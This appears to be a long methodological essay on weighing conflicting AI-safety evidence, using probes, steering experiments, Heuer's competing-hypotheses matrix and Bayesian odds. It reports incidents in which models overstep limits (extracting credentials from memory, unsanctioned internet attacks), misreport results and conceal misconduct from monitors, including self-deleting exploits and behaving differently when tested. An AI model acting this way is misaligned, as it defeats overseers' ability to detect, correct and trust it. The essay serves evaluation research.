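One check is to give the transcript to an ordinary language model and ask it to guess what the first model was thinking. Anything it can guess from the text alone is poor evidence of a hidden thought. Another check is to remove the sentence about reward and run the task again. If the remarks about grading persist, the verbaliser was not simply echoing that sentence. If they disappear, the result is ambiguous, because the sentence may have prompted the model itself to think about grading.

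Assessors can also be too quick to blame a tool. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 for cheating, an automated grader flagged some runs in which the model's account sounded honest. After skimming them, peralice suspected bugs in the grader, but a closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misreported the numbers used in its code. Before the company writes off its probe, someone should compare the flagged conversations with records of what the model did, because the model's own account could be part of the deception.

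### Several explanations that fit equally well

Sometimes every tool works and the evidence still cannot single out one explanation. This is called non-identifiability. Suppose a network's output is *y*, and two internal quantities, *u* and *v*, happen to be equal on every test input. Then three explanations fit the data perfectly:

*y* = 2*u*, *y* = *u* + *v*, *y* = 2*v*.

More test inputs of the same sort will never distinguish the three explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher has to increase *u* by 1 while holding *v* fixed. The output will rise by 2 under the first explanation, by 1 under the second and not at all under the third.

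In a language model, *u* might represent "this file is off limits" and *v* "someone will check this file". The two ideas often occur together, so a model that leaves the file alone could be following the rule or avoiding detection. The reason would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release the model.

Some of this ambiguity can remain even after researchers intervene on the model. In toy models described by Méloux and colleagues, several incompatible circuits explained the same behaviour. Similarly, sparse autoencoders can learn different dictionaries from the same activations if training starts from different random numbers. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend repeating an analysis with several random seeds and reporting which findings recur. A finding that appears with only one seed is too fragile to decide a release, and one that recurs could still be wrong because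 the method may have the same bias every time.

### Behaviour that depends on context

Mythos Preview scored better than earlier Anthropic models on almost every measure of alignment. But when external testers started it partway through a conversation in which it already appeared to be sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as those models to continue the sabotage. An average over ordinary situations would reveal little about this tendency.

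Auditors can look for the cause of a disagreement by changing one element of the situation at a time, such as the opening turns, the tools available or the stated goal. The version of the model matters too. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so experimental results from an early version may not hold for the version a developer plans to ship.

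### Using interventions to break a tie

If a feature is active during a bad action, such as concealment, it may have driven the action, restrained it or merely represented it. Researchers can try to tell these apart by removing or amplifying the feature and observing the model's behavior. If removing the feature makes concealment rarer, this suggests that the model was using the feature. If amplifying it produces concealment, the feature can cause concealment, though the model may not have relied on it in the original episode.

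In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change. When the user objected that it had done this before, the model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points in the session. When Anthropic strongly amplified the feature, the search became less common because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also made the search less common, but because the model no longer considered looking in memory and went about the task by ordinary means.

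In some other situations, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, and refusals dominated only at higher strengths. Anthropic concluded that the feature represents both the idea of the forbidden action and a negative attitude towards it. A team that tried only one strength in one direction could have mistaken the feature for only a safeguard or only a cause of harm. Teams need to test several strengths in both directions and read the transcripts, because a falling rate of misconduct does not show why the rate fell.

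An intervention can also change behaviour that the researchers did not mean to change. Adding a direction for feeling peaceful or relaxed made Mythos Preview take more destructive actions in coding sessions, apparently because the model deliberated less. If removing a "deception" direction also makes a model terse or confused, it may deceive less only because it does less overall. Researchers can check for such effects by measuring unrelated behaviours and repeating the experiment with irrelevant directions. For one such control, Anthropic used the difference between sentences like "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

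A null result, in which nothing changes, is harder to interpret. The model may not use the feature, or another part of the network may have taken over. The researchers may have chosen the wrong direction or applied it too weakly, or the behaviour may already have been too rare for a drop to be visible.

An experiment on evaluation awareness shows how to narrow these possibilities. Anthropic inhibited representations of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview and then repeated its audits. Cooperation with human misuse rose the most, while power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The model also mentioned tests less often, so the intervention clearly had an effect. But Anthropic had kept it weak enough to avoid garbled output, so some awareness may have remained. The small changes in power-seeking and self-preservation are therefore evidence that awareness has little effect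 on them, but they do not rule out a larger one.

The company could have the model answer the flagged conversations again while subtracting the probe's direction from its activations. If the model replaces false statements with true ones more often than it does when random directions are subtracted, the probe has detected something that affects the model's honesty. If nothing changes, the alarm is still unexplained, and the company should not treat it as cleared.

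### A checklist for a disputed finding

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims. The dimensions are meant for comparing research methods, but they also work as a list of questions to ask about a single disputed finding.

| Dimension | General question | Applied to the company's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Does removing the probe's direction have more effect on conversations with higher scores? |
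| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | In what share of known lies does removing the direction make a real difference? |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Does the alarm persist if someone retrains the probe on a fresh sample or rewords the conversation? |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Does removing the direction reduce deception and leave other behaviour alone? |
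| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people understand and predict the model? | Do assessors who see the scores predict new answers better than assessors who do not? |

Causal validity does most to separate a concept that is merely present from one that the model uses. Barez and colleagues measure necessity by comparing how strongly a behaviour appears with and without the component:

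necessity = 1 − (behaviour with the component removed) / (behaviour normally).

If a model lies in 40 of 100 test conversations, and in 30 after researchers remove a component, necessity is 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. The component accounts for a quarter of the lying on this test. Sufficiency is the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers keep only that component working normally. Specificity is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours, counting increases and decreases alike. If the removal changes lying by 10 points and two control behaviours by 15 points each, specificity is 10/40, also 0.25, and three quarters of the measured change is in the control behaviours.

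Barez and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theoretical basis for deciding what score is good enough, that scores depend on the task, and that a full evaluation can require too many resources to be practical. A company with two weeks left could start by testing stability, because rewording conversations and retraining a linear probe take little time. An alarm hardly justifies a week of causal experiments unless it persists when someone rephrases a question.

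### Concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure. Anthropic also found that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while the model was covering up misconduct. Much of the apparent conflict disappears once readers know which model versions and transcripts each finding describes.

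The cover-ups occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions with earlier versions of the model, so rarely that they would hardly affect an average score. The researchers selected these transcripts because something had visibly gone wrong. The internal evidence helped to settle whether the model had recognised what it was doing, but it did not uncover misconduct in conversations that looked innocent.

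In one case, the model had been told not to read database records that held the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search and saw the answer by accident. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error around it to avoid suspicion. It had said so in its written reasoning, so the features mostly confirmed what a reader could already see.

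The internal evidence contributed more in a second case. The model exploited a configuration file to gain permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the exploit to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which is a plausible technical reason. But features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbaliser described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than one result alone, but both read the same model's activations on the same text and could be wrong for the same reason.

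Anthropic believes the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its users' tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk can rise while alignment improves because the model is more capable and works with less supervision, so each rare failure can do more damage.

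A sceptic could reply that a model that had become better at hiding misconduct would also get better scores. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups in the final version, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its earlier monitoring had found them in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If the rate had stayed at one in a million, there would be about a 37% chance of finding no cases in a million transcripts from the final version. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about three million transcripts. The behavioural audits don't settle the question either. Anthropic admits that the audits struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents occurred, and that a special 24-hour review before internal use also missed those incidents.

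The inhibition experiment counts somewhat against the sceptic. When researchers suppressed an early version's representations of being tested, its deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. If the model had behaved honestly only because it recognised the tests, its scores should have risen much more, provided the intervention removed most of that recognition. A more direct test would put the final version into the situations that had led to cover-ups and look for the same features. The published internal analyses of cover-ups include only earlier versions.

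### Test awareness in Mythos 5.2

The dispute over Mythos 5.2 concerns one figure. In 43% of audit transcripts, the judge tied test awareness to a concrete choice (a score of 6 or more). The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, whose critique quotes the November system card, a score of 1 meant no sign of awareness, and a score of 2 to 5 meant weak evidence of awareness, or awareness unconnected to anything the model did.

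Anthropic does not treat a model's awareness of being tested as a fault in itself. Under its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Claude may notice a test but should behave consistently either way. cheema credits the company with acknowledging that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. Anthropic still kept its misalignment risk rating at low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

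The 43% is not the share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test. That share could be much higher, because transcripts scoring between 2 and 5 include some with awareness and others where the evidence is weak. Partly for this reason, cheema finds the prevalence of awareness surprisingly unclear. The 43% also cannot be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which came from a different method and included awareness that had no effect on the model's choices.

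It is also a judge's interpretation of internal readings. A judge who sees "this looks like a test" in the readings shortly before a refusal may connect the two, even if the model would have refused anyway. The comparison with earlier models also depends on the number of transcripts. With 100 per model, the gap between 43% and 36% would be about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 per model, the gap would be more than three standard errors.

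cheema's main criticism, that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour, matters because the direction can vary. In the experiment on Mythos Preview, suppressing awareness increased cooperation with misuse, which suggests that awareness had been making the model look safer. The drop in cheating when peralice told Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark points the same way. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a study that steered models towards and away from test awareness, warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they think nothing real is at stake. Awareness could then make a model look more dangerous than it is. The 43% could contain both kinds of case.

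Anthropic could estimate the effect by rerunning each transcript that scored 6 or more from just before the choice, once normally, once with awareness suppressed and once with an irrelevant direction. It could then report how often the choice changed and whether it changed for better or worse. In April, it published a similar but broader comparison for Mythos Preview, with separate results for misuse, harmful instructions and deception.

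## Comparing rival explanations of the evidence

Checking inputs, tools and interventions will settle some disagreements between methods, but several explanations often remain. In the opening case, the model may be deceiving its users, or the probe may be reacting to innocent conversations about fraud. People facing such a choice tend to settle on one explanation early and then look for evidence that supports it. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, devised a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this habit, and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

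### Heuer's eight steps

Analysts first list every explanation worth considering, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds, because they can't choose an explanation they haven't listed. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would have expected to see but did not.

Next, the analysts draw up a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. They work row by row, judging how well each finding fits every hypothesis, rather than starting with their favourite hypothesis and looking for evidence that supports it. Once the matrix is full, they reword hypotheses that turned out to be vague, add any they missed, and delete evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.

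The analysts compare the columns only after this, looking mainly for evidence against each hypothesis. Heuer reasons that any amount of evidence can fit a false explanation, while one solid contradiction may be enough to reject it. The leading hypothesis is therefore the one with the least evidence against it. In the sixth step, the analysts identify the few items of evidence the result depends on and ask what would follow if one of them were mistaken or planted. They then report how likely each hypothesis is and, finally, name future observations that would change their minds.

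Heuer left the decision to the analyst, who may overrule the matrix's result but has to explain why.

### Why evidence that fits every hypothesis decides nothing

Heuer compares the problem to a doctor reading a thermometer. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause fever. Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals.

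The company in the opening case has several thousand test conversations in which its model behaved well. Both an honest model and a deceptive model that recognises tests would produce such conversations, so another thousand of the same kind would not help anyone choose between the two explanations.

Mythos 5 itself made this mistake during the AISI hacking tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's report on the model's reasoning, describes how the model noticed that a software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. From this it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent planted by the designers of the exercise, but a human developer who uses a coding assistant would have the same file. The model also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise had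 to be solvable, which assumes the conclusion. The researchers catalogued 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning because that conclusion allowed the model to continue its task.

### The AISI incident and the two explanations

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately made the test conditions permissive to find out what the models can do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI had run seven models 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Investigators found no resulting harm.

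The test set-up was partly at fault. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. The instructions for some tasks also mistakenly prohibited using a network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to use the prohibited network in seven of ten runs with these faulty instructions.

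Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations on 23 October. Both replayed the incident in simulation and found that newer Anthropic models behaved much better. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models also recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed.

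Anthropic and AISI could both be right: training may have contributed, and nobody has shown by how much. Neither organisation is a neutral judge of whether the set-up was to blame, because Anthropic trained the models and AISI designed the tests. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### Four hypotheses

"Training improved the models" and "the models recognised the test" are too vague for a matrix, because both can be true. They become distinct if each one predicts what a newer model would do in the same situation if it did *not* recognise a test:

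- Under the training hypothesis, it would behave about as well as it does now.
- Under the recognition hypothesis, it would behave about as badly as Mythos 5.
- If both contributed, its behaviour would fall clearly between the two.
- If the set-up or chance explains the change, the newer models are no better in any of these ways. They faced easier conditions or were lucky.

### The evidence

AISI's broader experiment put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

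A narrower experiment replayed the original incident from just before a key step. In long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary to add up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue for 50 turns in a simulator. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

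Anthropic used replays to test how the attack starts. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of attempts, but in 13% after researchers inserted thoughts about harm to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once Mythos 5 had started, it stopped by itself in 2% of cases. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of attempts.

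The matrix sets these results beside two internal findings from Anthropic's earlier system cards.

| Finding | Training | Recognition | Both | Set-up or chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same 100 exercises, attempts fell from 60% to between 0% and 1% | Fits | Fits | Fits | Strongly against |
| Newer Anthropic models voice suspicion of an alignment test more often | Fits | Fits | Fits | No bearing |
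| When newer models hold back, they mostly cite harm or the limits of the task | Fits | Fits | Fits | No bearing |
| Thoughts about harm cut Mythos 5's rate of starting from 83% to 13% | Fits | No bearing | Fits | No bearing |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continue an attack that is already under way | Fits poorly | Unclear | Fits | Fits |
| Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, and its reasoning showed more awareness of a possible alignment test | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |
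| Mythos 5.1's rate of bad actions varies widely between simulations | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Internal: Mythos 5 did not always say so when it recognised a test | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | No bearing |
| Internal: suppressing test awareness in an early Mythos Preview barely changed its deception scores | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | No bearing |

### Reading the matrix

The results in the top row nearly rule out chance. Mythos 5 completed 500 runs, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 completed 300 each. Repeated runs of one exercise are not fully independent, but even if each exercise counted only once, the gap between about 60 attempts in 100 and one or none would be far too large to be luck. The live tests are much weaker evidence. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

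The same row rules out the set-up as the whole explanation, because the models faced the same exercises, but the set-up could still affect particular comparisons. Opus 4.8, an older model, tried to deliver malicious code in only 8% of runs. However, it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so AISI thinks a longer test might have produced a higher rate.

AISI's caution rests mostly on the second row, which is less diagnostic than it looks. Newer models are generally better at recognising tests, so their suspicions would have become more frequent whether or not those suspicions changed their behaviour. The absence of an increase would have been strong evidence against the recognition hypothesis, but the increase is consistent with both that hypothesis and the training hypothesis.

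The third row is one of those Heuer would delete. A model that refuses because it cares about the maintainer will write that the attack is out of scope, and so will a model that refuses because it thinks someone is grading its ethics. Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. This difference helps predict what Mythos 5 would do if the obstacles were removed, but it doesn't explain why the model's successors improved.

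Anthropic's experiment with inserted thoughts gives the training hypothesis some support by showing one way the training could have worked. If the new training makes a model consider harm early on, the attack should become much rarer even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. But a sudden thought about harming real people might itself make a model suspect an alignment test, and nobody appears to have checked for that.

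The replay results count against a broad improvement from training. Mythos 5.1 almost never carried an attack through in the 100 exercises, but in the replay it often continued one even though, when asked separately, it said this would harm real people. However, the replay started from a position that Mythos 5 had created and that Mythos 5.1 might never have reached by itself. A model can learn not to start an attack without learning to stop one already under way. The gap between statements and behaviour also depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in Mythos 5.1.

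The size of the improvement also depends on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports another Anthropic assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for the earlier model. The 30% rate is still far above the 0.3% in AISI's exercises, but the tests counted different actions, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, a developer who quoted only the lowest figure would give a misleading impression.

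The internal findings are mild evidence against test recognition being the whole explanation. If Mythos 5 sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it, the 2% figure understates its awareness, and the difference between it and its successors is smaller than it appears. When AISI asked Mythos 5 directly what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted the idea. The suppression experiment used a different model and probably removed only part of that model's awareness. The later internal test-awareness scores quoted by cheema come from general audits and don't include Mythos 5, so they can't show how often it recognised tests without saying so.

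The matrix omits UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) because its results mostly concern a model's belief that nothing is real, whereas the dispute over Anthropic's models concerns the belief that someone is testing their alignment. The paper reports that OpenAI's newer model behaved worse than its predecessors. In the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It also stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. These results don't refute the idea that recognising a test improves behaviour, because a model that believes nothing is real may feel free to attack, while one that believes someone is judging its character has a reason to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues separate the two beliefs because they bias results in opposite directions.

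### How much depends on a few items

If an assessor simply counted the cells with evidence against each hypothesis, "both" would rank first with none. It is the most plausible of the four, but by less than the count suggests. "Both" covers every mixture from nearly all training to nearly all recognition, so almost any result fits it. A method that looks for contradictions tends to favour vague hypotheses because they are hard to contradict. It would be more useful for a developer to know how much training and recognition each contributed, but the matrix doesn't show this.

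The case against training as the whole explanation depends on two rows of the matrix, the replay and the variation between simulations, which are the only ones that separate it from "both". The case against recognition depends on two internal findings from other settings, neither of which is strong. Several rows also depend on the assumption that a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. AISI acknowledges that this reasoning and the models' answers to questions both come from the models under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify them. If the assumption is wrong, the rows on voiced suspicion and stated reasons are both unreliable, so an assessor should not count them as separate support.

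### Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

The easiest next step would be to divide AISI's existing runs by whether the model's output expressed suspicion of an alignment test. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5.1's output expressed no suspicion in half of its 300 runs. If the model held back only when it recognized a test, and its output always showed this, about 90 of those 150 runs should contain an attempt to deliver malicious code, the same 60% rate as for Mythos 5. But AISI's figure of 0.3% amounts to one attempt in all 300 runs. Recognition could therefore explain the drop only if the output expressed suspicion in almost every run, or if the model often recognized the test without mentioning it.

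Interpretability evidence could settle whether silent recognition explains the result. Researchers could check for active representations of being tested in the runs where the model voiced no suspicion. They could then suppress those representations in Mythos 5.1 and repeat the 100 exercises. A rate of attempts that stayed near zero would favour training as the explanation. A rise to about 60% would favour recognition, and a rate of 30% would suggest that both contributed. With 300 runs, the margin of error around 30% would be about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

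As in other steering experiments, the researchers would need to compare the result with that of steering along an irrelevant direction and check that the model could still do the permitted part of the exercise. If the rate stayed near zero, they would also need to show that the suppression had removed the recognition.

The opposite experiment is easier. Researchers could tell Mythos 5 that an exercise is a test of its alignment and see whether its 60% rate falls. If the rate barely changed, recognising the test would seem a poor explanation for the good behaviour of later models. If the rate fell to zero, that would show that recognition can produce the improvement, though something else might have caused it in the later models.

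AISI could also make the test harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated environment whose transcripts no tested model could reliably distinguish from real use. This is harder to do for cybersecurity, because real exercises often contain simulated parts and a model has good reason to expect them. The models in that study predate Mythos 5.1, so AISI would have to measure again whether the newer model recognises the test.

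Heuer's last step is to identify observations that would change the conclusion. The recognition explanation would gain support if attacks by newer models clearly rose as the exercises became more realistic, or if a cluster of similar incidents occurred in real use. A long period of monitored use without such incidents would support the training explanation, provided that the models had regularly faced comparable temptations and that the monitoring worked. Whether the monitoring would work is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues recount that in one of Anthropic's own, separate incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

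### Does the method improve judgement?

Heuer's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Experiments with analysts give that description little support.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, published by Paul Lehner and colleagues in 2008, reports an experiment with 24 participants, half of them experienced in intelligence analysis. The participants tried to work out what caused a fatal explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989, using evidence that arrived in instalments. They tended to read new evidence as favouring the explanation they already preferred. Heuer's method reduced this bias, but only among the inexperienced participants. The groups were so small that this difference between novices and professionals could easily be unreliable.

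In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami ran a more exacting test, using a problem with a calculable answer. Fifty intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the person's characteristics and how common those were in each tribe. One group had recently trained in Heuer's method and used it, while the other had no such training and worked as it liked. The trained group was better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent. Combining the analysts' judgements statistically helped far more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

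Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how analysts use the method. They randomly assigned 50 analysts to use it or not on a task that also had a calculable answer, then coded their written working. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. The two papers share two authors and have very similar designs, so they should not count as two fully independent failures of the method.

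In a 2019 article and a 2020 book, *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses that the British government taught its analysts. The method did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the tendency to give extra weight to information because of where it comes in a sequence. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared the method with a procedure based on the rules of probability. Neither made people more accurate or better at handling pieces of evidence that depended on one another.

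The matrix itself may be part of the problem, because it can hide how strongly a finding favors one hypothesis over another. Suppose a finding would turn up in 90% of cases if one hypothesis were true and in 30% if its rival were. An analyst could reasonably write "fits" in both columns, and the matrix would not record the threefold difference. Counting contradictions makes this worse, because it ignores how strongly each finding supports the hypotheses that remain. It also ignores how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

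### What defenders reply

Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a handbook on structured techniques together, doubt that laboratory experiments can settle the question. Experiments usually test individuals on short exercises, whereas analysts are supposed to use the method in teams on problems that take weeks. A good analysis can also reach a wrong answer if the evidence is incomplete or an adversary has tampered with it, so it may be unfair to judge a single analysis by whether its answer was right. In his chapter, Heuer recommends the method especially for controversial issues, where analysts want a record of what they considered and how they reached their judgement.

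This reply is partly convincing. The researchers in the tribe experiment supplied all four hypotheses, so they did not test whether the method helps people think of explanations they would have missed. That help may be the method's main benefit for AI developers. A team that writes down "the model recognised the test" as a possible explanation before looking at its results is at least less likely to forget it.

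But if the method's purpose is to produce a clear record and a wider list of explanations, nobody should offer a completed matrix as evidence that the conclusion is accurate. The reply's point about teams and longer problems is a reason to run better experiments, but it isn't evidence that the method would do well in them.

The parts of the method worth keeping are listing the rival explanations, judging each finding against all of them, checking which findings the conclusion depends on, and stating in advance what would change it. The experiments directly support only the second of these, because trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful. The other three take little effort and leave a record that a reviewer can challenge. Developers have less reason to count contradictions or to believe that filling in a matrix protects anyone from bias.

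The company in the opening case could have three assessors fill in the matrix separately before they discuss it. If one writes that the probe's alarm fits an honest model and another writes that it doesn't, they have found a disagreement that an experiment may be able to settle. They would also need to replace "fits poorly" with an estimate, because the phrase could mean that a finding is half as probable under one hypothesis as under another, or only a hundredth, and that difference may change the release decision.

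## Turning findings into a probability

To replace "fits poorly" with a number, an assessor needs to estimate how probable each finding would be if the model had the problem and how probable it would be if the model did not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The assessor then uses this ratio in Bayes' rule to update their earlier estimate of the probability that the model has the problem.

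### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

If a method has detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the likelihood ratio is *d*/*f* when it raises an alarm and (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) when it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds *o*, which correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

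The two ratios can differ a lot in strength. If a method flags half of all flawed models and 5% of sound ones, an alarm multiplies the odds that a model is flawed by 10, but no alarm only cuts them roughly in half.

### The opening case in numbers

The figures below are invented for illustration. The company starts with a 5% probability that its model has a serious hidden problem, then considers the findings one at a time.

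| Finding | *d* | *f* | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe raises an alarm | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 30% |
| The feature search finds nothing | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 18% |
| The behavioural audit is clean | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 8.5% |
| The same audit, if a flawed model would recognise it | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 17% instead of 8.5% |

A probe that catches 80% of flawed models can be right far less than 80% of the time when it flags one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models like the one being evaluated have the problem, and the probe catches 40 of them. If it also flags 95 of the 950 sound models, only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

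The last row shows that a clean result barely changes the probability if a flawed model would recognise that it is being audited.

These rates apply to whole models, but the company's probe flags individual conversations. At a 1% false alarm rate per conversation, a sound model would produce about as many flags as the company saw. The company can use a ratio of 8 only if it defines an alarm as more flags than sound models usually produce and confirms that its own count qualifies. Otherwise, the probe has not raised an alarm in the sense the table assumes.

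### What a null result is worth

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as its detection rate, which depends partly on whether the search covered the right material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The scan identified three incidents. It did not include a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material to share with METR. The detection rate for that set was zero, regardless of how well the scan could detect incidents in the transcripts it covered.

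Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the earlier scan, but finding four out of four is also compatible with a detection rate as low as about 47%. Known incidents are also probably easier to find than any still undiscovered.

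When an audit does find failures, auditors who know its detection rate can estimate the total number, including those it missed. If each failure has a 30% chance of detection and the audit finds three, the best estimate of the total is about ten. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that when the detection rate is unknown, such an audit gives only an upper limit on how well aligned a model is. In the paper's toy model, if larger models are harder to audit, audited alignment can stay level while true alignment falls.

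Repeating a search that found nothing helps less than it seems to, because "a serious hidden problem" covers many different flaws. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that flattery was easy to spot in ordinary conversation because it appeared in nearly every answer. Another model always gave positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, so an investigator who never mentioned Anthropic saw nothing odd. Suppose half the flaws a company fears are obvious, with a 90% chance of being found in a search, and half are subtle, with a 10% chance. The average detection rate is 50%, but after one empty search, any remaining flaw has a 90% chance of being subtle. Two empty searches therefore leave 41% of the original probability of a flaw (before allowing for false alarms), whereas they would leave 25% if each search independently had a 50% chance of finding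 any flaw.

Some flaws won't show up in any amount of ordinary testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the documents they give it, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies. If a failure occurs once in a billion test inputs, testing a million inputs has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, so a million clean transcripts have a likelihood ratio of about 0.999. The failure could still become common after release, when conditions change.

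Hilton hopes that white-box methods, which look inside the model, will do better here, because the branch that checks the date should be somewhere in the network even when it is inactive. The evidence so far is against them. Hilton's team estimated the probabilities of rare outputs, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, from language models with one to four layers. Their best white-box method did better than simple sampling but worse than black-box methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output.

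Anthropic's August risk report has the same issue. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. According to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, many of the later claims depend on this one, because they treat the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. In the terms used here, the first claim is that *d* is high. If that is wrong, all the null results lose their value together, so an assessor should not count them as separate reassurances. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

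### When two findings share their errors

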